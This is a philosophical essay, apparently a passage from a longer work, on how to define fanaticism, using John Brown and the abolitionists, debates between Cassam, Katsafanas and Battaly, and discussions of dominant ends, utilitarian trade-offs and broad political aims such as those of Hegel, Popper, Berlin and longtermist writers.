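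His second question is a good one, because it is hard to describe slavery too harshly. But it concerns only whether Phillips's language was proportionate to the evil. A person could still be fanatical in how they opposed slavery. If Brown had killed five children to frighten their parents into opposing slavery, it would not have been absurd to call him a fanatic, however important freedom is.

Cassam's version is more careful. He takes the phrase "perverted ideals" from Hare, who used it in 1963 to explain what made fascists dangerous. By 1981 Hare had changed his mind and wrote that people could be fanatical even about sound moral opinions, because what mattered was their attitude to them. Cassam prefers the earlier view but makes room for the later one by distinguishing two senses of the word:

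- A fanatic in the *weak* sense is willing to trample on other people's interests and ideals in pursuit of his own ideals, and to sacrifice his own interests to them.
- A fanatic in the *strong* sense does the same for ideals that are morally objectionable.

Cassam uses "fanatic" without a qualifier only for the strong sense. Brown was not a fanatic in that sense, because his ideal was good, but he may well have been one in the weak sense.

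Suppose a supporter of slavery is as much like Brown as possible. He also believes that Providence has chosen him, and he kills five of his neighbours at night because they oppose slavery. Under Cassam's condition, he is a full fanatic and Brown is a weak one. As Katsafanas objected, we learn nothing new about either man from this, because we already knew that one of them was fighting for slavery.

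Brown and the man who fights for slavery can be equally certain, equally unable to tolerate disagreement and equally ready to kill, and a criterion of fanaticism is meant to capture these features. Cassam could reply that the two men can't be so alike, since a man who fights for slavery must be content for some people to own others. But they can share these features despite that difference, and Cassam's weak sense already groups them together. It would be simpler to call both men fanatics and to say separately that one of them had a terrible goal.

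Removing "perverted" wouldn't make Cassam's account neutral, because he also requires the fanatic's contempt for other people's interests to be unwarranted. Abolitionists had no duty to respect anyone's interest in keeping slaves, but the men at Pottawatomie also had an interest in staying alive. If their support for slavery meant that Brown didn't have to respect that interest, his contempt was warranted. If he still had to respect it, his contempt was unwarranted even though his ideal was good, so he meets Cassam's condition about contempt but not the one about perverted ideals.

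### The case for rehabilitating fanaticism

Some political theorists think that philosophers have been too quick to condemn fanatics. Olson (2007), in *The Freshness of Fanaticism*, studied the speeches of Phillips, who called himself a fanatic and argued for breaking up the Union. Olson uses them to define zealotry, which he treats as the same thing as fanaticism, as a strategy of dividing the public into friends who support a position and enemies who oppose it, and putting pressure on the moderates in between. On this definition, a fanatic need not be irrational or intolerant and can be a passionate democrat. *The paradox of fanaticism*, a paper published in June 2026, also treats fanaticism as a distinct kind of political logic instead of dismissing it as irrational zeal.

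One of Olson's examples, which Cassam retells, is the abolitionist Stephen Foster. In 1842 Foster stood up uninvited at a meeting and began to lecture against slavery. The audience threw him down a flight of stairs. He went on to lecture at other gatherings, including a Quaker meeting, and people attacked him each time.

Cassam thinks that arguments like Olson's run together two claims. The weaker claim is that people have used "fanatic" to discredit admirable campaigners. New Humanist's *Who are you calling a fanatic* makes this point when it warns defenders of reason that others once used the word against the Enlightenment and the struggle for equality. Cassam can agree, because a word that people have misused may still have a proper use. The stronger claim needs an argument like this:

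1. The radical abolitionists were fanatics.
2. They were admirable.
3. They were admirable because of their fanatical opposition to slavery.
4. So fanaticism can be admirable.

Cassam rejects the first premise. Some abolitionists proudly called themselves fanatics, but that doesn't show they were right to do so. Wilberforce's remark about being an incurable fanatic is even weaker evidence. Katsafanas thinks Wilberforce was accepting the label and claiming that fanaticism can be good as well as bad, but Wilberforce was mocking the charge. He also hardly resembles Brown, since he worked through Parliament, which banned the British slave trade in 1807.

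William Lloyd Garrison, who led the radical wing of the American antislavery movement, is a better test. He demanded the immediate and unconditional end of slavery, which his critics thought was as fanatical as anything could be. Cassam relies on a study by the historian Aileen Kraditor, who found that Garrison was much more flexible than this suggests. He admitted he was uncertain about some of his opinions and invited discussion that might change his mind. He wanted the antislavery society to admit members of every religious and political view. He was a pacifist who rejected all government based on force, and he thought that enough propaganda could wake the conscience of even the worst slaveholder.

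Even Garrison's refusal to compromise was partly tactical. If abolitionists asked for everything at once, anyone who wanted to meet them halfway would have to concede more. Garrison's followers also said repeatedly that they would make practical alliances with people who disagreed with them if they could keep their principles. Cassam uses this against Olson. Garrison drew a line between friends and enemies to make moderates choose, but he didn't think the people on the other side were irredeemably evil.

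Battaly disputes part of this portrait. Garrison may have listened to moderates and slaveholders, but he would not have revised his belief that slavery was wrong, and she thinks he was right not to. He was therefore less open-minded than Cassam's description suggests, but he still wasn't a fanatic by Cassam's criteria, since his certainty about slavery was not misplaced. On Katsafanas's account, he could simply have been devoted.

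Olson's definition has a different problem in that it counts too many people as fanatics. As Cassam points out, politicians of every kind try to divide voters into "us" and "them", so if that were enough to make someone a fanatic, many politicians in Western democracies would be fanatics. Olson also requires ardent devotion to a cause, which excludes a consultant who divides voters for a fee. But the definition still includes a woman who cares passionately about getting a bypass built and tells undecided councillors that they are either for the village or against it. Dividing people this way is also a strategy, which people can drop when it stops working, whereas the fanatic in Churchill's remark can't change the subject even when that would help him.

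### Radicals and fanatics

Cassam says that Olson has described radicalism. Radicals are dissatisfied with the status quo and want sweeping, rapid change to bring it into line with their ideals. They are willing to go outside the usual political institutions, they don't mind being rude, and they are very sensitive to compromises that would betray their goal. This description doesn't require certainty or contempt. A fanatic also need not be a radical, since he may be fanatical about keeping everything as it is.

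Radicalism isn't good in itself. Cassam's examples of radicals include Donald Trump, whom he doesn't admire. He thinks radicalism and moderation are each useful when the other is doing harm. A moderate who tried to balance the interests of slaves and slave owners would have had to leave some people in slavery, and gradual reform would have prolonged their suffering. So anyone who finds moderation inadequate in such a case can choose radicalism and needn't defend fanaticism.

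This is a good answer to Olson, but it works partly because Garrison is a convenient example. Brown lost patience with people like Garrison. According to Emerging Civil War's *But his soul goes marching on* (2019), he concluded that most abolitionists were "all talk" and needed action. A defender of fanaticism can put Brown in the first premise instead, and the argument then becomes much harder to deny. Calling Brown a radical rather than a fanatic doesn't help, because Cassam accepts that one person can be both, and the methods he lists for radicals include arson and violence.

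But the other premises become harder to defend. People who admire Brown may admire his courage or his hatred of slavery, and Garrison had both. The two camps also overlapped more than this contrast suggests. Schlager Group's *Wendell Phillips* describes the eulogy for Brown in which Phillips, an ally of the pacifist Garrison, saw the raid as the beginning of a new age of insurrection against slavery. A man can praise an insurrection without being willing to lead one, so the eulogy doesn't make Phillips a fanatic, but it suggests that some of the talkers were glad somebody had acted.

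### Fanaticism as a virtue

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought fanaticism was cruel but valuable in part. In *Emile*, quoted by Katsafanas, Rousseau calls it a grand and strong passion that makes a man despise death and gives him an energy that "need only be better directed" to produce the most sublime virtues. If Rousseau is right, the way to reform a fanatic is to direct his passion toward a better cause.

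Devon Arthurs changed his creed and then killed his roommates, which suggests that a new cause may not cure a fanatic. If a fanatic is driven by a need to defend himself against disagreement, a new cause will give him new people to disagree with. Katsafanas similarly argues that changing the goal would be enough if the fault were only in the goal, but if the fault is in how the fanatic relates to his values, he has to change as a person, which is much harder.

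Battaly agrees with Rousseau that fanaticism can be good, but she gives exact conditions. Her definition is neutral, so she can ask whether fanaticism is a virtue without having assumed the answer. She distinguishes two kinds of virtue that it might be:

- An *effects-virtue* is a stable disposition that produces a preponderance of good effects. This depends on the context, so the same disposition can be an effects-virtue in one society and not in another.
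- A *liberatory virtue* must have liberatory content. The agent must be aware of oppression, be motivated to resist it, and be motivated to make progress towards liberation and the future flourishing of all.

Suppose a man is obsessed with ruining a rival sugar merchant, and organises boycotts that do a lot to weaken slavery. If his obsession reliably does more good than harm, it is an effects-virtue even though he doesn't care about the slaves, but it isn't a liberatory virtue. An abolitionist's obsession isn't one either if he wants to free the slaves and then enslave their former owners, because he doesn't want everyone to flourish. Brown clearly knew about oppression and wanted to resist it, but it is less clear how far his concern for everyone's flourishing extended to the men he killed.

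Battaly therefore considers the goal, but only after deciding who is a fanatic. This is better than including the goal in the definition. She doesn't claim that fanaticism is a virtue of character, which would have to consist partly of good motives and values. That is consistent with her neutral definition, since a person can be obsessed for all sorts of reasons.

### Whether devotion would do as well

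Katsafanas accepts that fanaticism can have good effects. He thinks it reasonable to assume that slavery would have lasted longer without people like Brown, who were willing to suffer and to make others suffer, though he offers no historical evidence for this. But he doesn't think much follows from fanaticism's good effects, because paranoia would also do more good than harm in some circumstances and would still be a defect.

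Katsafanas's main reply is that devotion could produce the same benefits as fanaticism. A devoted abolitionist also knows about oppression, resists it and keeps going when others give up, but doesn't treat every disagreement as an attack. Fanatical liberators also endanger the people they liberate, because someone with an exaggerated sense of threat can easily become an oppressor. His example is the French Revolution, which turned into the Terror. Germaine de Staël, who lived through the Revolution, blamed the Terror on fanaticism, although Cassam notes with surprise that she also thought a little fanaticism might help a worthy cause.

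To answer this, Battaly would have to show that fanaticism achieves something that devotion can't. Katsafanas says this claim isn't obvious and would need a substantial argument. On his definition of fanaticism, it's probably false. If Kraditor is right, Garrison kept moderates under constant pressure as a deliberate tactic, and didn't need to feel threatened by them to do so. This counts against one possible argument for the claim, that a fragile person puts more pressure on the undecided because their indifference hurts him.

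The argument is easier on Battaly's definition. Her fanatic needn't be fragile, so she can say that the danger Katsafanas describes comes from a feature that isn't part of her definition. She can also point out that Katsafanas's devoted person may have many other commitments and may drop the cause to help a friend. An obsessed campaigner who neglects her friends will usually have more time for meetings and pamphlets. If a campaign is short of people, that extra time could decide whether it succeeds, although she may also exhaust herself or drive away volunteers who want to see their families. A devoted person could choose to work just as hard, but she might then count as obsessed too, and Katsafanas and Battaly would be recommending the same person under different names.

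Much also depends on what the fanatic would have been without his fanaticism. Katsafanas compares him with a devoted person, but a man who stops being a fanatic may just lose interest, and Katsafanas himself says that fanatical devotion to liberation may be better than indifference to it. Brown's fanaticism was at best unnecessary if he would otherwise have become another Garrison. But if he would have done nothing, it may have been an effects-virtue, provided that it did more good than harm.

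People were having this argument in Brown's lifetime. *Fanaticism*, an anonymous note published four months before Harpers Ferry, said that a kind of fanaticism "seems essential to any great success", but suggested that the world might have progressed more steadily and safely without it, because people with balanced minds work more slowly but achieve more lasting results. The note gave no evidence for either claim. Settling the matter would require comparing many campaigns, including those in which fanatics wrecked a cause that others might have won.

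### The person, the cause and the acts

Whether Brown was a fanatic, whether his cause was just, and whether his acts were justified are separate questions, though arguments about him often treat them as one. A man might be as fragile and obsessed as any fanatic and spend his life guiding escaped slaves to Canada, in which case both his cause and his acts are good. A soldier who fights slavery without any strong feelings may shoot prisoners because he finds guarding them tedious. A fanatical defender of slavery may do nothing worse than write letters to newspapers, which don't publish them.

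Brown's cause was just. Whether he was a fanatic depends on which definition we use and, on Katsafanas's definition, on facts about his mind that the surviving evidence may not reveal. Either way, whether he was right to kill depends on what else he could have done, how likely he was to succeed, and who would suffer. Someone could think that slaves and their allies were entitled to use force against slavery, and still condemn Brown for taking men from their homes at night and killing them. The raid on Harpers Ferry has to be judged separately. The first person the raiders shot there was Heyward Shepherd, a free black railway worker.

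Brown was nearly right that only blood would end slavery, since it took a civil war to end it. This supports his view that persuasion was not enough, but it doesn't show that a raid by about twenty men was a reasonable way to begin. That objection is to the plan, so it would apply equally to a calm man who had the same one.

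## Agents whose aims are broad

John Brown had a definite aim, which was to end slavery. An abolitionist who wanted only that could have stopped campaigning when the United States abolished slavery in 1865. Many people have much broader aims, such as the greatest happiness for everyone or a perfectly just society. The criteria of fanaticism are harder to apply to them, because almost anything they might neglect, sacrifice or suppress seems to be part of what they want.

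### Many goods, wide scope and vagueness

An aim can be broad because it includes many goods, because it covers many people or a long time, or because nobody has defined it precisely. Parents who want their daughter to be healthy, educated, kind and musical want many goods for one person. A doctor who wants to eradicate polio permanently wants one fairly precise thing for everyone. A politician who wants national greatness may have only one good and one country in mind, but he would struggle to say what greatness consists of.

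Wanting many different things usually restrains people. If violin lessons make their daughter ill, parents who also want her to be healthy have a reason to stop the lessons without giving up anything they believe in. A goal that covers everyone tends to have the opposite effect, because the agent can't ignore anybody. A doctor trying to eradicate a disease has to worry about a remote valley where parents refuse the vaccine, since the disease could spread again from there.

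Vagueness mostly affects certainty. If the politician's wars leave his country poor and hated, he can say that greatness never meant wealth or popularity. Charles Freeman protected his belief similarly when he said he did not know how long a scriptural day was. But a vague aim can also make its holder listen to others. A woman who wants human beings to flourish, and admits she isn't sure what that means, has a reason to talk to people who live differently from her. We would have to see whether she uses the vagueness to explain objections away or to learn from them.

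### Why counting goals doesn't work

Battaly's fanatic has a goal that dominates nearly everything else he wants. In one sense, though, almost any reasonable agent has a single goal. Suppose a woman's preferences, including her preferences about gambles, meet four conditions:

1. *Completeness*: for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
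3. *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles are orderly, we can assign a number, called a utility, to every outcome so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. We can therefore describe her as maximising one quantity. But the same is true of anyone with orderly preferences, whether a saint, a miser, or a man who divides his weekends between his garden, his mother and a choir. If having one goal meant maximising one quantity, it would not distinguish fanatics from other people with orderly preferences.

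Rawls (1999) notes in *A Theory of Justice* that an economist's utility function only represents the outcome of a person's deliberation. It doesn't show how he arrived at his preferences, and he couldn't have used it to form them. The man with the garden cares about his garden, his mother and the choir, and utility isn't a further thing he wants.

The theorem even leaves out the person who best deserves to be called single-minded. Anna, the campaigner who gave her petition lexical priority over her daughter, would rank these results from best to worst:

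- She collects 11 signatures and misses the school play.
- She collects 10 signatures and sees the play.
- She collects 10 signatures and misses the play.

If her preferences were continuous, some gamble between the best and worst results would be exactly as good to her as the middle one. But suppose she gives the petition priority even when only a chance of a signature is at stake. She then prefers any chance of the eleventh signature, even one in a million, to seeing the play. If the chance is zero, she gets the worst result, which is worse to her than the play. No probability makes her indifferent, so we can't represent her preferences with a single utility of this kind.

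### Rates of trade-off

A more informative question is how much of one good an agent would give up for another. Suppose Dora and Erik are mayors of neighbouring towns. Each can afford to run 300 buildings, and clinics, schools and libraries all cost the same. Dora values only clinics and always wants more of them, so her total value is *c*, the number of clinics. Erik values all three, but each additional building of the same kind matters less to him. His total value is √*c* + √*s* + √*l*, where *s* and *l* are the numbers of schools and libraries.

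Both mayors maximise a single number. Dora runs 300 clinics. Erik runs 100 buildings of each kind, which gives him 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 points, whereas 300 clinics would give him only about 17.3. The difference is clearest if we ask how many extra clinics each would want in return for closing one school:

| The town has | Dora wants | Erik wants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clinics and 100 schools | any gain at all | just over 1 |
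| 100 clinics and 4 schools | any gain at all | about 5.4 |
| 100 clinics and 1 school | any gain at all | 21 |

In the last case, Erik loses √1 = 1 point by closing the only school. To make up for it, he has to go from 100 clinics to 121, because √100 = 10 and √121 = 11.

Frida, a third mayor, also values clinics, schools and libraries, but each one adds the same amount to her total, which is *c* + *s* + *l*. When the buildings all cost the same, she doesn't mind how she divides the money. If clinics become 1 per cent cheaper, she can afford 303 of them, and she closes every school and library. At the same prices, Erik would run about 102 clinics and keep nearly 100 of everything else. Frida's town ends up like Dora's, even though she values as many goods as Erik does.

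Rates of trade-off therefore preserve part of the criterion about overriding goals, but they miss an agent whose goal merely crowds out his other thoughts. They are also hard to observe, since Frida may look balanced until prices change. A lopsided rate alone also doesn't make someone a fanatic. Dora has odd priorities for a mayor, but she isn't a fanatic if she accepts being outvoted by the council and opens a school.

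### Dominant ends

Rawls explains why a sensible person might want one aim that takes priority over all the others. Someone planning a holiday may long to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum, and have no standard for choosing between Rome and Paris. If she had a single final end, she would only have to work out which trip served it better. Rawls calls such an end *dominant*. An *inclusive* end is a plan that puts many aims in some order.

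A dominant end has at least lexical priority over everything else. For Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, it was serving God and thereby saving one's soul. Loyola thought people should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only if it served this end, and should otherwise be indifferent between them. Such a person can still play games and enjoy his friends' company. Thomas Aquinas allowed amusements as long as they didn't hinder the final end, and rest makes people better at serious work. The believer's life might therefore look varied to an observer, who would see that one end dominated it only if a friendship began to get in the way, because the believer would then have no reason to keep it.

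Rawls thinks that the extreme nature of views that put one end above all others is "often concealed by the vagueness and ambiguity of the end proposed", so saving one's soul sounds less alarming than getting rich. If God is good and his intentions are unclear, a believer who serves him above all else still has to weigh honesty against kindness, like everyone else, because the end settles very little. When someone states the end clearly, as political power or material wealth, "the underlying fanaticism and inhumanity are manifest".

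Rawls argues that caring about pleasure, which is one quality of feeling, above everything else is as unbalanced as wanting to maximise one's power over other people. Pleasure might seem a better candidate than other aims because it is definite enough to measure but doesn't commit anyone to a particular way of life. A hedonist can find it in chocolate, roses or love. But the hedonist still needs judgement to choose between a short, intense pleasure and a long, mild one.

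This suggests a way to question people with grand aims. We could ask the politician what he would do if national greatness required the deaths of 10,000 conscripts. If he says it depends on what the country would gain, he is weighing greatness against something else. If he says greatness always comes first, he has a dominant end, which the vague phrase made hard to see.

But Rawls concedes that subordinating every aim to one dominant end doesn't strictly violate the principles of rational choice, and says only that it still strikes us as irrational, "or more likely as mad". It wouldn't have struck Loyola that way, and two people who disagree about religion could agree on everything Loyola would give up and still disagree about whether he was mad to give it up.

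Rawls also has to defend himself against the charge of fanaticism, because he gives the principles of justice lexical priority over efficiency. He answers that justice is achievable and makes only limited claims on each person, through particular duties. Once their institutions are just, people are free to pursue their own good within them. An agent who aims to maximise a total, by contrast, always has more to do. This distinction is helpful, but people can also be fanatical about a goal they could complete, as Hare's Nazi is in wanting a village without Jews.

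### Sacrificing people whose welfare counts

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, is a good test case because his aim covers everyone and welfare can include many goods. He values clinics and schools much as Erik does, since the hundredth clinic does less good than the first. But he values welfare itself as Frida values buildings, because each unit is worth the same to him wherever it occurs.

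Suppose an agent who aims to maximize total welfare can build a ring road. It would save 100,000 residents a little time, worth 0.1 points of welfare to each, or 10,000 points altogether. It would also ruin three families, who would lose 3,000 points each, or 9,000 altogether. The total would rise by 1,000, so he builds the road. He has sacrificed the families, even though he hasn't sacrificed any other value to his aim, since their welfare was part of that aim and he counted all of it.

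A criterion about sacrificing other values can't detect this. Katsafanas makes sacred values part of fanaticism, and his account has a similar problem. A utilitarian who thinks that only welfare has value in itself automatically meets the two conditions for a sacred value that forbid trade-offs, because he has nothing to trade welfare for. Whether his commitment is also dialectically invulnerable depends on the individual utilitarian.

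The best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it ignores the separateness of persons. It makes sense to suffer at the dentist's today to avoid worse pain next month, because the same person benefits. But the three families don't get the residents' shorter journeys. Rawls describes how a hedonist might overlook this difference by reasoning that if a person ought to maximise pleasure in his own life, it seems natural for a group to maximise the pleasure of the group. This step is safe only if it doesn't matter that some people bear the losses and others get the gains.

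A utilitarian can reply that he knows people are separate. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that utilitarians can value each person's welfare individually. On this view, a large enough gain to others can justify one family's loss but doesn't cancel it. Such a utilitarian would regret what happened to the families and want to compensate them. He can add that refusing to act also harms people. If he had to choose between ruining three families and letting 300 others be ruined, most people would want him to consider the numbers.

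This is a convincing defence of the utilitarian's attitude, but a less convincing defence of the road. No resident who loses a few minutes a day has a complaint nearly as serious as a ruined family's, and it is hard to see why 100,000 small complaints should add up to a bigger one. But even if this objection succeeds, it shows only that the utilitarian is wrong about what people owe each other. He doesn't despise the families, and he would abandon the road if someone found a mistake in his figures. He would also accept being one of the people it ruined, and so passes Hare's reversal test, but that is little reassurance because a sincere Nazi can pass it too.

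### Coercion on everyone's behalf

G. W. F. Hegel thought that a goal could be dangerous because it was so general. In his lectures on the philosophy of history, he described fanaticism as enthusiasm for something abstract, combined with hostility to the established order. One of his examples was the Terror of 1793–94, during the French Revolution. In the *Philosophy of Right*, he explains it roughly as follows:

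1. The revolutionaries wanted freedom and equality in general.
2. Any actual institution gives particular people particular powers. A court has judges, for example, and an army has officers.
3. So every institution seemed to violate equality, including those that the revolutionaries had created themselves.
4. They could act on their aim only by destroying institutions and the people who held power in them.

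The history of the French Revolution partly fits Hegel's argument. In 1793 the Convention, France's revolutionary parliament, approved a democratic constitution and then suspended it until peace came. Its leaders later sent one another to the guillotine. But France was fighting several foreign powers as well as rebels at home, so fear of defeat could explain much of this without Hegel's theory about abstraction. His argument also applies only to people who reject every particular version of what they want. Someone who wants equality and will accept a flawed tax law as a step towards it can build something.

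In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper contrasts piecemeal reformers, who look for the worst evils and try to remove them, with utopian planners, who rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He argues that utopian planners have to concentrate power in a few hands. Their changes will upset many people for years, so they have to ignore most complaints, and then they can't find out which were reasonable. Because they change so much at once, they also can't tell which change caused which result. If two planners have different blueprints, no experiment can settle which ideal is better, and they may end up fighting over it.

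One objection is that some problems need sweeping reform. In July 1948 the British government took over most of the country's hospitals on a single day, and it would be strange to call this utopian tyranny. Newspapers could still attack the new health service, and voters removed the government three years later. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper accepts that piecemeal reformers may attempt large changes. He thinks they differ from utopians mainly in being more cautious and better prepared for surprises. This distinction is better for identifying fanatics because it concerns how people pursue a broad aim and doesn't count the breadth alone against them.

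Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) explains how someone can feel entitled to coerce the people he claims to be helping. We sometimes force people to do things for their own good, as when we make a child go to school, and Berlin didn't think this was always wrong. He objected to the claim that a person's "real" or rational self has already chosen what he is being forced to do, so that nobody is coercing him. An official who believes this can't learn anything from a protest. If a man refuses to join a collective farm, the official concludes that the man's real self would have joined, and takes the refusal as a sign of how much help the man needs.

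Berlin also rejected the belief that all genuine goods must fit together in a perfect society. If such a society were possible, hardly any sacrifice for it would be too great. Believing that it is possible can remove the restraint that usually comes from wanting many goods. Erik protects his last school because he knows that more clinics won't replace it. A planner who expects the revolution to bring health, learning, liberty and order together has much less reason to protect any of them in the meantime.

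Someone who works for the whole of humanity can count a critic among the people he is helping, so he may treat her objection as a mistake about her own interests. A fanatic with a narrower aim knows that he is acting against the critic he silences. The benefit that the broader agent expects is also so large that almost any amount of force looks small beside it. Because his aim includes everyone, he can't withdraw and leave other people alone, as a sect can.

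This assumes that the agent is right about what would benefit people. If he thinks he might be wrong, the breadth of his aim gives him a reason to let them speak, because they know things about their own lives that he needs to learn. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, defended free discussion partly by arguing that anyone who silences an opinion assumes he can't be mistaken. A utilitarian who agrees with Mill may still use force, as every state does, but his own aim gives him a reason to leave the people he coerces able to prove him wrong.

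### The worst atrocities since 1800

Philosophers mostly argue from a few cases, but one group of writers has tried to count the harm that fanatics do. These writers are longtermists, who consider improving the far future one of the most important things people can do now. They identify ideological fanatics by three features: absolute certainty that they have found the truth, a division of the world into good people and evil ones, and a readiness to use any violence that serves the cause. Each feature comes in degrees, and the most dangerous fanatics rank high on all three. Someone who lacks absolute certainty, such as a Nazi who thought in probabilities, might still change his mind. None of the features concerns how broad the aim is, so we could look for them equally well whether someone wants to purify a village or the world.

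The group lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten deadliest account for 68 per cent of the deaths, and the group judges that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of them. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule over the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states. They counted only intentional mass killing, so they left out epidemics and any famines they considered accidental. They split the Second World War into three entries. They admit that several of these choices are debatable and that they aren't historians.

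Their result is weaker than it sounds, because they needed only to judge that fanaticism was one of the few most important causes. Other causes might also reach eight out of ten by that standard, and they think competition for power was present in essentially all atrocities. The result also depends on the starting date. They estimate that the Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800, so greed would look more harmful over a longer period.

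The list shows that people with very broad aims have done enormous harm. The Taiping rebels in nineteenth-century China, for example, fought to cleanse the world of demons, in a war that killed more than 20 million people. But we can't tell from the list whether their broad aims made these people more dangerous, because nobody has counted the people with equally broad aims who never hurt anyone.

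Some readers who commented online thought the writers had been too kind to their own side. One, an Indonesian studying sociology, pointed to Indonesia's anti-communist purge of 1965–66. Between 500,000 and a million people died, and the United States supported the killers while presenting liberal democracy as a way to free everyone. One of the writers replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame and that the killings violated liberal principles. Another commenter objected that Marxists defend communism in the same way, saying that leaders such as Stalin didn't live up to its principles.

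The writer's better answer was that liberal governments have to hide such operations because they violate the governments' own safeguards, and that a free press, courts and elections help people expose them later, whereas Leninist parties concentrate power on purpose. This difference is real, but it did not help the Indonesian victims, who could not vote in American elections. When an agent's aim covers the whole world, its openness to correction may protect only the people who are able to correct it.

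Another commenter warned that longtermism could produce its own fanatics, because a dogmatic person might calculate that an almost infinite future justifies anything he does now. For example, if he believes that a quadrillion people could live in the future, he might value a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of that future at a million lives, and assassinate a politician to achieve it. This reasoning is close to decision-theoretic fanaticism, which someone can accept calmly and give up when a friend finds a flaw in the argument, so the commenter was right to mention dogmatism as well as the calculation.

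The writers had already conceded something similar about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available. They think it might become fanatical, partly because its principles are more abstract than liberal ones such as the rule of law. They also suggest that moral aims can be harder to satisfy than selfish ones, since an egoist might be content with a galaxy or two, while a utilitarian could regard every unsettled galaxy as a waste. They don't think caring about scale is a fault, but they fear that advanced AI could let a few fanatics impose their aims permanently, even without controlling a state. One commenter thought the safest response was to spread power widely, since nobody can guarantee that a benevolent ruler will stay benevolent.

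### The danger of maximising

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned effective altruists in 2022 that maximising is perilous because it means putting everything else aside for one thing. He thought this was a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing, and he didn't think anyone could be that sure about what is good. In his view, most effective altruists stay out of trouble because they are moderate people with an ordinary mixture of values, who don't follow the idea of doing the most good to its conclusion.

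Suppose that Erik is right about what matters, but a fourth mayor, Greta, forgets that libraries have any value. She runs 150 clinics and 150 schools, which is the best plan by her own measure. That plan scores √150 + √150 ≈ 24.5 by Erik's measure, when a score of 30 was possible. Suppose instead that she keeps 30 libraries just because people seem to like them, and runs 135 clinics and 135 schools. Her score falls from 24.5 to about 23.2 by her own measure, but rises to about 28.7 by Erik's. Keeping the libraries therefore lowers her score only slightly if her list of goods was complete, and prevents most of the loss if it wasn't.

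A careful maximiser could get the same benefit by including her doubts in the calculation. If Greta thinks libraries might be valuable, she will keep some of them while still maximising expected value. So her first plan was dangerous because she was certain she had left nothing out. But Karnofsky's advice is still useful, because people often leave things out of a calculation without realising it, and moderation helps protect those things too.

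### Whether a truly broad aim can be fanatical

If libraries were the only thing missing from Greta's plan, she could correct it by adding them. This might suggest that a broad aim, one that includes everything that matters, can't be fanatical. Such an aim would include the welfare of the agent's opponents, their freedom to disagree with him, and the friendships he would lose by working too hard. An agent who imprisoned his critics to advance it would damage part of what he wanted.

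This is a good argument about some aims. Suppose a minister values liberty as Erik values schools, so that the scarcer it becomes, the more of everything else he needs in exchange for giving up a little of it. He has a strong reason not to abolish liberty, but he may not act on it. He may persuade himself that he is only suspending liberty for a while, as the Convention suspended its constitution, and that everyone will have more of it afterwards. If we then said that his aim was never broad, we could tell who had a broad aim only after seeing how they behaved, and we couldn't use the breadth of a person's aim to predict whether he was dangerous.

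When an agent's aim is broad, the criteria of fanaticism that concern only what the agent wants come close to failing. Counting an agent's goals puts Frida in the same group as Erik, and the utilitarian who built the ring road sacrificed nothing outside his aim. Criteria that concern how an agent holds the aim work better.

Suppose two utilitarian ministers each plan to build a dam that would flood a valley, displacing 2,000 villagers to bring clean water to 200,000 people in a city. Both use the same figures and give the same weights to each person's welfare. Then an engineer reports that the river is drying up and the dam will never fill. The first minister publishes the report, lets the villagers take him to court, and cancels the dam when other engineers confirm the finding. The second has the engineer arrested, because he is certain the dam will save lives and thinks nobody has a right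 to delay it.

The two ministers' aims are equally broad, but the second has closed his mind to evidence and claimed a right to suppress opposition. He already meets some of the longtermist writers' criteria for fanaticism. On Katsafanas's account, he may be only an authoritarian, like the official who calmly closes newspapers, unless he also can't bear anyone to doubt the dam after he has lost the power to build it.
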